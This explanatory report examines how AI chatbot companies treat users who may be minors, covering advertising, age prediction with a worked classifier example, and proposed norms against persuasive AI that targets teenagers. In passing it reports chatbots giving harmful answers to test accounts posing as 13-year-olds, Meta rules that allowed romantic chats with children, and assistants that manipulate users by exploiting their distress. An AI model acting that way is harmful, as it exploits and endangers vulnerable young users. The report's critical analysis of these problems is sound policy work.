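The law in all three places lets the army advertise on a gaming channel she watches, as long as nobody uses her data to deliver the advert. Georgia's limit on the use of her data also ends on her 16th birthday, a year before she could enlist with a parent's consent. In Germany, the ban on profiled adverts would protect her until she turned 18.

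## How AI companies treat users who may be minors

American law mostly allows chatbot companies to show adverts to 16-year-olds. OpenAI has chosen not to when it recognises that a user is 16. Other companies have made different choices, and most of their rules for teenagers also depend on the company recognising which users are teenagers.

### Which companies use chats for advertising

Kopp surveyed nine companies between April and June 2026. The Center for Digital Democracy reports that seven of the nine were "confirmed or likely" to show adverts in AI chats, use chats to target adverts elsewhere, or both.

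Her detailed table shows that the evidence is firm for four of the seven companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon sell adverts inside their assistants and use the conversation to choose which adverts to show. Meta keeps adverts out of its chatbot but uses the chats to target adverts on its other services.

For Google, Snap and xAI, the evidence is less direct. Google says it doesn't use chats in its Gemini app for advertising, and the app had no adverts in June. But Google shows adverts in AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, so whether it belongs on the list depends partly on what counts as a chat. Snap says in its help pages that it may use people's data to personalise adverts, and brands can run their own AI agents in Snapchat. In August 2025, Elon Musk announced paid placements in the answers of xAI's chatbot, Grok, but Kopp found no confirmation that they had appeared.

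The figure of seven is for users in general, so it doesn't mean that seven companies use teenagers' chats to advertise to them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all restrict adverts for users they recognise as minors, though Microsoft still shows those users non-personalised adverts.

The other two companies are TikTok, which has no separate chatbot, and Anthropic, which pledged in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts. Anthropic also said it would be open about any change to this policy. Kopp discloses that she used Claude to help research and draft her report. This is a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's good result, but the pledge is public and easy to check.

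| Chatbot | Who can use it | Adverts in the chat | Chats used to choose adverts | Treatment of known minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13 and over | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Yes | No adverts; a separate teen version |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 18 and over | No | No | Not allowed to use it |
| Gemini (Google) | 13 and over, or 18 in some regions; younger children under a parent's supervision | Not in the app, but in AI Mode | Google says no for the app | Extra content filters |
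| Meta AI | 13 and over | No | Yes | Adverts chosen only by age and location |
| My AI (Snap) | 13 and over | Snap has tested sponsored links | Likely | Parents can restrict access |
| Grok (xAI) | No age verification | Not confirmed | Likely | A Kids Mode, only in the mobile app |

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI has published more about teenagers than any other company in the survey. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

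- to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- to treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- to be open about what they can expect

The announcement lists subjects that need extra care, including self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Selling, recruiting and political persuasion are not on the list. A conversation that pushed Dana towards an expensive skincare routine might come under body image, but only a more general rule would cover one that pushed her towards an academy.

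In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot is meant to avoid romantic talk, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it reminds teenagers more often that they are talking to an AI and that they should take a break. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but cannot read the conversations.

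Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Much the same cues made the caring chatbot more popular with adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Removing them takes away one source of a chatbot's influence on any topic, but leaves the other main source, a large supply of facts and arguments.

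### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI promises on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* not to show adverts on accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. In January, it limited this promise to its advertising test. The help page no longer includes that limit, though it still describes the adverts as a test.

The rule covers accounts, but people can also use ChatGPT without logging in, and they may then see adverts. A 15-year-old who opens ChatGPT on a library computer could therefore see one. OpenAI says these adverts are suitable for all audiences. The advert would probably be for something harmless, because OpenAI bars adverts for alcohol, gambling, dating and politics.

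If Dana had an account with her false birth year, and OpenAI believed it, she would see adverts as adults on the free plan do. OpenAI would choose them based on the subject of her current conversation and, unless she changed the settings, her past chats and the facts ChatGPT had saved about her. Advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks, unless she chose to message one of them through an advert.

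She could turn personalisation off, but the current conversation would still influence which adverts she saw. She could also remove adverts without paying, but she would then get fewer messages and no image generation. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for homework might accept those limits to avoid adverts.

OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. Search Engine Journal reports that in April the company stopped blocking adverts by default beside medical, legal or financial advice. Whether a teenager with acne sees an advert could therefore depend on what they write. "My skin gets worse before every race" sounds like personal health, but "Which ingredients help with acne?" might count as general advice and have an advert below the answer.

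### What businesses may do with the models

The protections in an AI developer's own chatbot don't automatically apply to products that other companies pay to build on its models. The Claude app is for adults only and has no adverts. But Kopp lists Claude among the models behind Amazon's assistant Alexa for Shopping, which includes sponsored products in its answers. On a shared Echo device, the assistant responds to anyone who speaks to it, including children. Snap's My AI, which is open to 13-year-olds, uses models from OpenAI and Google.

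Developers do set some rules for these businesses. OpenAI's October 2025 *Usage policies* forbid anyone to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also ban promoting unhealthy dieting to minors and shaming them for their appearance. If Dana's skincare assistant ran on an OpenAI model, it could recommend a cleanser to her but could not tell her that her skin looked disgusting. A remark such as "Imagine racing without worrying who's looking at your face" falls between those two, because it plays on her embarrassment without openly shaming her.

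The brand would also have to find out she was a minor. Age prediction is a feature of ChatGPT, so the brand's assistant would not get it just by using the same model. OpenAI offers outside developers teen safety policies they can build into their products, and Anthropic has guidelines for organisations that serve minors.

OpenAI's rule on politics is stricter and applies whatever the user's age. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* also says that the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. Under these rules, a party could not build a chatbot on an OpenAI model to win over 16-year-old voters in Britain.

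Anthropic moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it relaxed a broad ban on campaign material to allow more political writing. It continued to prohibit deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Either company's rule would bar a campaign from using a chatbot to single out first-time voters, but neither is aimed at military or college recruitment. An AI recruiter would be subject to the general rules against manipulation, which are harder to apply because the company must judge how the recruiter persuades people as well as its purpose.

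### Whether the rules hold in practice

A company's policy is good evidence of what it has promised, but not of what its chatbot does. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. Because it chose prompts likely to produce harmful responses, the result doesn't measure how often teenagers' ordinary conversations are harmful. OpenAI introduced its principles for under-18s and its age prediction after the test.

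Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, has tested several of the other chatbots. According to Kopp, it rated Gemini "high risk" for children and teenagers in September 2025. In January 2026 it described Grok as "among the worst" for child safety and found that its Kids Mode did not work well even when switched on. This flaw matters more than the lack of a published policy, because parents who turn on Kids Mode would reasonably expect it to work.

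In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Two months later it announced new parental controls over teenagers' chats with its AI characters.

OpenAI now publishes its own tests of how its models treat under-18s. They cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods, but not persuasion on a company's behalf. The outside tests also concentrated on dangerous or sexual content, so they show little about whether the companies keep their promises on advertising. The Center for Digital Democracy noted in August 2026 that no outside party had audited OpenAI's age-prediction model.

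Researchers could check OpenAI's advertising promises with the sock-puppet method that Solarova and colleagues used on TikTok. They would need one account that gave a teenager's age, one that gave an adult's age but behaved like a teenager's, and one that gave an adult's age and behaved like an adult's. The second would be the most informative, because its adverts would show whether and how quickly OpenAI recognised a teenager.

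### How OpenAI estimates age

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating how old someone is, from asking for a birthday to checking a passport. OpenAI starts with the birthday a user gives and adds what it calls age prediction. In January 2026 it said the signals included the age of the account, the hours when someone uses it and how that use changes over time. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics people discuss.

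If Dana asked for help with school essays at four every afternoon, ChatGPT might move her into the teen version even though she gave a false birthday. A 19-year-old student could have similar habits, so OpenAI is likely to mistake some adults for teens and some teens for adults. An adult placed in the teen version can keep using it or verify her age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country.

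In December 2025 OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version when it was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information. Its current help page, however, describes accounts that start in the adult version and move to the under-18 version after an updated age prediction. This suggests that OpenAI accepts a stated adult birthday at first, even though it knows very little about a new user.

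### What a 90% accurate classifier would do

OpenAI has not published its system's error rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 200,000 of them minors, and its software correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults.

| | Software says minor | Software says adult | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Adults | 80,000 | 720,000 | 800,000 |
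| Total | 260,000 | 740,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a company had one million users, 200,000 of them minors, and its software classified 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly, the company would treat 20,000 minors as adults and 80,000 adults as minors. About 31% of the people it flagged as minors would be adults, because there would be four times as many adults to misclassify. If only 5% of users were minors, the same software would flag 45,000 minors and 95,000 adults, so 68% of those it flagged would be adults.

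Most age-prediction software estimates the probability that a user is a minor, and the company decides how high it must be before the teen rules apply. With a lower cut-off, the company misses fewer minors but applies the teen rules to more adults. The best cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is.

Call the probability *p*, the cost of wrongly restricting an adult *A*, and the cost of wrongly exposing a minor *M*. Treating the user as an adult has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, since it does harm only if she is a minor. Treating her as a minor has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. The second is lower when:

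*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If exposing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should apply the teen rules whenever the chance that a user is a minor exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, even if the user is probably an adult.

In the invented example, a user the company knows nothing about has a 20% chance of being a minor. That is above the threshold, so she should start in the teen version, as OpenAI promised in December. Once the software classes her as an adult, the chance falls to 2.7% (20,000 out of 740,000), and the company can lift the restrictions. Keeping everyone in the teen version would make sense only if exposing a minor were more than 36 times as bad as restricting an adult.

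The threshold can differ between protections. An adult mistaken for a minor loses very little by seeing no adverts, but loses something important if they can't get a straight answer about a medicine. It would therefore be reasonable for ChatGPT to stop showing adverts at a much lower probability that the user is a minor than the one at which it starts to limit its answers. However, the company loses money on each adult who sees no adverts, which gives it a reason to set the threshold for adverts too high.

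### Measured errors and the price of stricter checks

Public evidence is better for software that estimates age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs in 2024. The average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in its 2014 tests. The programs were generally less accurate for women's faces than for men's.

A three-year error in estimating age hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but it could make Dana appear to be the 19-year-old she claims to be. A company that wants to catch most 17-year-olds this way has to set the threshold well above 18 and ask many people in their early twenties for further proof. The invented example leaves out this difficulty, because its software distinguishes a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old as well as it distinguishes a 13-year-old from a pensioner.

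These results are more relevant to OpenAI's selfie check than to its age prediction, which they don't measure because it relies on how people use their accounts. Once someone has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account, so a 17-year-old who passed the selfie check by mistake could lose her protection until she turned 18.

Asking everyone for identification would prevent many of these errors but would reduce privacy, mostly for adults. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age, which reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at one of its suppliers might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

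Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting documents, but the company has to analyse what people discuss and when they are awake. Meta has gone further, using software that analyses height and bone structure, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Kopp. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that OpenAI said in September 2025 it would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and that it might ask for ID in some countries. But OpenAI also has to analyse adults' accounts to find the teenagers.

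A company can avoid much of this trade-off for adverts by keeping them out of the chat for everyone, as Anthropic has done with Claude. A wrong guess about Dana's age would then not expose her to adverts. This is harder for OpenAI, because adverts help pay for its free service, and many of the teenagers it wants to protect can't afford a subscription.

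## Which norms have been proposed for persuasive AI and how they stand up

Most AI companies' rules for teenagers deal with dangerous or sexual content, and few deal with chatbots that sell, recruit or campaign for someone else. Child-rights groups, psychologists and privacy advocates have proposed norms that go further, but these are mostly aimed at businesses and rarely mention armies or political parties.

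### What the main groups want

The Center for Digital Democracy has the most detailed proposals on selling. Kopp argues that lawmakers should regulate what AI systems can do to minors as well as what data companies hold. She wants them to:

- make companies disclose what they have built their systems to maximise
- ban the most harmful practices outright, such as inferring a minor's emotions in order to sell to her
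- judge systems by their effects, so that a company whose system reaches a disproportionate number of minors has to show that it took adequate steps to prevent the banned practices
- stop outside data from flowing into a minor's chats, and chat data from flowing out to advertising systems, with no exception for consent

Under the effects test, a company could not excuse itself simply by pointing to Dana's false birth year. Kopp argues that the law should at least ban adverts personalised to minors. She would rather ban all advertising directed at children, but concedes that a full ban is the part of her plan most open to a free-speech challenge. Her plan does not cover political manipulation.

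UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, has ten requirements for governments and companies, such as protecting children's data and supporting their best interests. None mentions persuasion. UNICEF's *Industry Toolkit on Children's Rights and Digital Marketing* (Rau and Galea Baron, 2026) is more specific. It tells suppliers of advertising technology not to sort children into audiences by their personal data, and to prevent the use of AI to personalise marketing to them or read their emotions. Advertisers could still match an advert to the page or app where it appears.

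5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) is a voluntary procedure for companies whose AI affects children. Before building a system, a team must write down what it is for, precisely enough to expose the risks. 5Rights gives the example of a company that describes its planned product as "filters" for users' photos when it intends to show them how they would look after plastic surgery. By that standard, "answering students' questions" would not adequately describe an AI recruiter that an academy bought to raise applications. 5Rights also warns against assuming that younger children are always at greater risk, because a 15-year-old uses more services with less supervision than a five-year-old.

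Prinstein (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the American Psychological Association, said the central message of the association's advisory that year was that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth". Kaminske's *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* lists "reduced persuasive design" among the safeguards the association recommends. Prinstein also argued that most adolescents can't give informed consent to AI companies' vast and opaque data collection. Yet the advisory would let companies share adolescents' data if the adolescents make an informed choice to allow it. The two positions are consistent only if companies first make the request small and clear enough for a teenager to understand.

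### The industry's alternative

The advertising industry generally prefers to regulate itself, give users notice and leave further control to parents. The best example of self-regulation is probably the British system, in which the ASA requires adverts to be obviously identifiable and forbids adverts aimed at under-16s from exploiting their "credulity, loyalty, vulnerability or lack of experience". In 2024 it ruled against four TikTok posts for a cosmetic surgery clinic, partly because viewers could not easily tell that they were adverts. So self-regulation can cover influencer marketing that the EU's ban on profiled adverts misses.

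The ASA also has some evidence that its rules on age-restricted products work. Over three months, automated profiles standing in for users of different ages received 82,657 adverts. Only 133 (0.16%) were age-restricted adverts wrongly shown to a child's profile or one with no clear age. The total seems to include adverts shown to adult profiles, so the rate for children alone could be higher. The ASA's claim that children approach adult levels of critical understanding by 12 is weaker, because it fits poorly with the advertising experiments.

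American self-regulation looks weaker, at least as Kopp describes it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asks advertisers to disclose their use of AI only when it "materially" affects authenticity, and the industry decides what is material. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the state legislature, that social media companies' voluntary commitments had done little to prevent harm. It recommended legislation on chatbots but acknowledged that the remedies are untested and the evidence on minors is limited. 5Rights accepts that parents have a central role, but not as a replacement for safe design.

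### Six norms for a chatbot that may be talking to a minor

These proposals suggest six norms for conversation. The table marks which parts are a synthesis that none of these groups has proposed in this form.

| Norm | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Name the sponsor and the aim in the conversation | Existing proposals cover sponsorship; telling the teenager the aim is a synthesis |
| Do not tailor persuasion to a profile unless the user is known to be an adult | Existing proposals cover minors; the rule for users of unknown age is a synthesis |
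| Do not use disclosed distress or insecurity as a lever | Proposed for marketing; the extension to armies and parties is a synthesis |
| Do not press for commitments that are hard to undo | Synthesis |
| Answer questions about armies, parties and products fully and even-handedly | Synthesis |
| Bind the paying institution as well as the AI company | Proposed for businesses; the extension to armies and parties is a synthesis |

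### Naming the sponsor and the aim

An AI recruiter could begin, "I'm an AI program. The academy pays for me and counts how many applications I get students to finish." Rau and Galea Baron want labels that interrupt children and that they can understand. Kopp wants companies to disclose what their systems maximise, mainly for regulators and researchers, because she doubts children can act on the information.

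Experiments with adults suggest that people need a notice of this kind. Kopp cites a study by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues in which a chatbot included adverts in its replies. Only 35.2% of participants believed they could identify advertising, and many mistook the product mentions for helpful context.

It is much less clear that the notice would protect anyone, since labels and warnings often did little in experiments to change what people wanted or chose. A sponsor could even use the notice to excuse what follows, by saying that the teenager knew. That is a good reason not to rely on this norm alone. But without the notice, Dana might not think to ask someone else, and outsiders would find it harder to compare the recruiter's behaviour with its stated purpose. The notice adds only one sentence, though it would perhaps lose the academy some applicants. The recruiter should also repeat it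 every so often, since by the third month Dana may have stopped thinking of the recruiter as the academy's.

### No tailoring unless the user is known to be an adult

Kopp and UNICEF would both ban personalised advertising to minors. 5Rights adds that a company that isn't sure of its users' ages can always give everyone the highest level of protection. Together, these ideas suggest that a chatbot should not tailor its persuasion to a stored or inferred profile until it has good evidence that the user is an adult. It could still use what users tell it to answer their questions, for example by not recommending a product to someone who has mentioned being allergic to it.

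Personal details made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the largest trial, which is a fair reason to question a ban on using such details. A ban could still be justified, because profiles are probably more useful for choosing whom to approach and when than for tailoring messages. And if tailoring adds little, honest persuaders lose little by giving it up.

The more serious objection is that adults would have to prove their age. An adult who refused could still use the assistant and would lose only the tailored persuasion. That loss is small enough to justify a cautious age threshold. The norm would also cost companies money, because adverts that don't use a profile usually sell for less, and a company might respond by cutting back the free service that many teenagers use.

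### No use of distress as a lever

UNICEF (2026) estimates from data on ten countries that more than two million children, about one in ten of those who have used AI, ask it for advice on things that worry them. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the American Psychological Association, which expects young people to be especially open to influence from AI characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. An AI sales assistant with a warm manner could therefore learn a lot about young users that would help it sell to them.

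The best experimental evidence for this norm is the trial in which manipulative assistants steered adults towards harmful choices. No one has run an equivalent trial with minors, but it would be wrong to exploit distress in adults as well as in minors.

In practice, the line is hard to draw. Dana is embarrassed about her acne, the cleanser may help, and an assistant that ignored her embarrassment would be rather cold. But it can respond kindly without using the feeling to sell, for example by saying "That sounds miserable before a race, and it's very common." Telling her "You don't want everyone staring at you on Saturday" would make her feel worse to get her to buy.

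An auditor could test for this by requesting the same product through two accounts and mentioning being unhappy on only one. If the assistant pushes harder, recommends something more expensive or follows up more often with the unhappy user, it is probably using that user's distress. A subtler difference in tone would be harder to prove.

Under the norm, companies lose sales when people are keen to buy. The norm should not ban a chatbot from ever recognising distress, because the chatbot would then miss a teenager who needs help. Kopp's version avoids this problem by banning inferring emotions only when the purpose is commercial.

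### No pressing for commitments that are hard to undo

None of these groups proposes a rule against pressing teenagers for lasting commitments, though UNICEF's toolkit comes close when it warns against emotional appeals that create urgency or scarcity. The main support for such a rule is research on the maturity gap, but applying that research to an enlistment form is an inference. A simpler argument is that the worse a mistake would be and the longer it would last, the less anyone should hurry a person into the decision.

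Enlistment and debt are obvious examples. Handing over data is another, because Dana can't take back what a company has already passed on or used to train a model. If an assistant asks for her phone number "so we don't lose touch," giving it is therefore a bigger commitment than it seems.

The norm restrains the chatbot but leaves a 17-year-old free to sign up, which meets the objection that she is old enough to make up her own mind. A better objection is that the norm applies too late, because an AI recruiter can get a signature through small requests without ever pressing for one. The norm therefore has to cover the whole series of conversations. The recruiter might explain enlistment and say where to find the form, but leave her to return to it another day and pass her to a person before she commits. Some teenagers who would have been glad they joined will drop out during the delay, and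 the army will count them as a loss.

### Full and even-handed answers

5Rights reminds companies that children have a right under the UN convention to reliable information from a variety of sources. None of the groups concludes from this that chatbots must answer teenagers' questions about armies, parties or products. One of 5Rights' suggestions for reducing risk is to stop an AI system from engaging with anyone who may be a child. If a company applied this to a general-purpose assistant, it would prevent teenagers from getting those answers there. A 16-year-old who can vote would then have to rely on whoever was willing to talk to her, probably the parties.

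The answers need to be accurate as well as complete, and the fact-heavy chatbots in the persuasion trials often gave inaccurate ones. A shorter answer with sources may be fairer than an exhaustive one that a teenager has no time to check.

People disagree about what counts as even-handed, and a company could pass off its own politics as balance. An imperfect but workable test is whether a well-informed person on each side would find their most important point in the answer, stated in a way they would accept. This test is harder to apply to a party's record than to a cleanser, and that difficulty is also a reason to leave the norm to companies' own policies. The Virginia commission advised legislators to regulate chatbots' design features and not their content, and an American law requiring balanced answers would likely face a First Amendment challenge.

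The burden falls mainly on sponsors. Nobody expects a party's chatbot to argue for its rivals, but after naming its sponsor it can describe the party's policy accurately, admit a drawback when someone asks about one, and say where to find the other parties' plans.

### Binding whoever pays

Rau and Galea Baron want advertising technology companies to write child-rights commitments into their contracts. UNICEF has separate guides for brands, agencies and platforms. Its *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) also includes recommendations for chatbot developers and the businesses that deploy chatbots.

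Contracts and procurement papers are unusually good evidence for this norm. West Point set its AI recruiter's goals before it had chosen a supplier, and whichever company won the contract would have had to work towards them. A rule for AI companies alone would still let the academy ask a less scrupulous supplier for the same thing.

Parties that share responsibility can blame each other, but this is less likely if each answers for what it controls. The academy would be responsible for the goal, the audience and the basis for payment, and the AI company for how the model behaves and keeping records that an auditor can read. The academy could also judge its supplier partly by how many applicants can correctly say how long they would have to serve. Even if no state can impose these terms, the academy can put them in its own contract.

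These duties would be expensive for small businesses. 5Rights replies that the duties should depend on the risk to children, not the size of the firm. A small company whose image generator could produce abuse material needs the same safeguards as a large one, while a large company's parcel-delivery chatbot may need no extra safeguards.

### Three conversations

Marcus, a hypothetical 17-year-old in Texas, asks a general-purpose assistant whether he should join the army. He says his stepfather shouts at him and he wants to move out by summer. To answer fully, the assistant would cover pay, training and the risk of injury. It would explain that a first contract usually carries an eight-year obligation, often partly in the reserves, and that he needs a parent's signature to enlist. It would also explain that recruits who sign up for delayed entry can withdraw before they leave for training,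 which a recruiter might not tell him.

Here the duty to answer fully conflicts with the rule against using distress. The army would give Marcus somewhere to live. That is relevant, and the answer would be incomplete without it, but it is also what a recruiter would stress to a boy desperate to leave home. The assistant can mention it once and then treat his home life as a separate problem, asking whether he is safe and suggesting a relative, a school counsellor or another place to stay, so that enlisting looks less like his only way out. If Marcus said the same thing to the army's own chatbot, it should stop trying to recruit him for the moment and put him in touch with someone who can help.

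Isla is 16, lives in Glasgow and can vote in next May's council elections. She asks a party's chatbot what the party would do about rents, because her mother is struggling to pay theirs. The chatbot should say which party it represents, explain the policy and make clear what powers a council has over rent. It may ask for her postcode to answer a question about who is standing, but it should not save her mother's money troubles and bring them up again the night before the poll.

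Isla's case also shows that the rule on lasting commitments needs careful wording. She can't take back a vote, but urging people to vote is what parties are for. The rule makes more sense if it covers only commitments that bind the teenager personally, such as a contract, a debt or the release of her data.

Chloe, 14, asks a shop's AI assistant what to buy for her spots, and a brand has paid for the assistant to recommend its $38 serum. A fair answer would probably start with a gentle cleanser and an inexpensive benzoyl peroxide product, and suggest a doctor if the spots are painful or leave scars. If the assistant recommends the serum instead and adds "Sponsored", it has disclosed the sponsorship but still given her worse advice. The ebook trial suggests that the label would do little to correct this.

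The shop could keep the fair answer and advertise the serum in a separate, labelled box, choosing the advert only by the subject of her question. That would satisfy all six norms as long as the advert was honest, although Kopp would prefer no advert. The brand would get less for its money and might stop paying.

### Persuasion for the teenager's own good

The norms seem least attractive when the persuader is trying to help. For example, a health charity might want a chatbot to use everything it can learn about each teenager to persuade them to stop vaping. UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* acknowledges that AI can encourage healthy habits, but warns that AI's tendency to flatter and agree can also reinforce unhealthy ones.

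Automated persuasion of this kind can work. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Amanda Graham and colleagues tested a text-message programme on 1,503 Americans aged 13 to 17 who vaped. The programme tailored its messages to details such as the user's age and quit date. Seven months later, 37.8% of those offered the programme said they had not vaped in the past 30 days, compared with 28.0% of the others. These results are self-reported. The trial compared the whole programme with no programme, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. In the Texas cafeteria experiment, boys bought less junk food after a lesson that was not tailored to individuals.

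Benefit alone is a weak justification for tailoring, because nearly every persuader can claim it. General Carden believed that the Guard was good for young people, and the skincare brand may well believe in its cleanser. The vaping programme has a better justification. The teenagers in its trial had chosen the goal themselves, having already said they were interested in quitting, and the nonprofit behind it had nothing to sell them. A teenager who asks for this kind of help should be able to get it without first proving that she is an adult, so the norm against tailoring needs an exception for it. The exception should end when she says stop, and the nonprofit should not use her answers for anything else.

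The same reasoning applies to her worries. If she has told the programme that she gets breathless in training, it can remind her of that when she is tempted, because it is her own reason for quitting. It should not exaggerate the danger to keep her frightened.

A teenager who vapes and doesn't want to stop is a harder case. Nicotine is addictive, so her reluctance to quit may not be entirely her own, and vaping companies have already tried to persuade her. A chatbot can still tell her openly what vaping does and offer help. A school might go further and have its homework assistant slip in remarks against vaping whenever she seems receptive, but the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion is a reason to doubt that this would achieve much. If she found out, she might also stop telling the assistant about her other worries.

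Emergencies are different because waiting for permission could be fatal. If a girl tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself that night, it should use whatever it knows about her to persuade her to call someone, whether or not she has asked it to, and it can do this openly.
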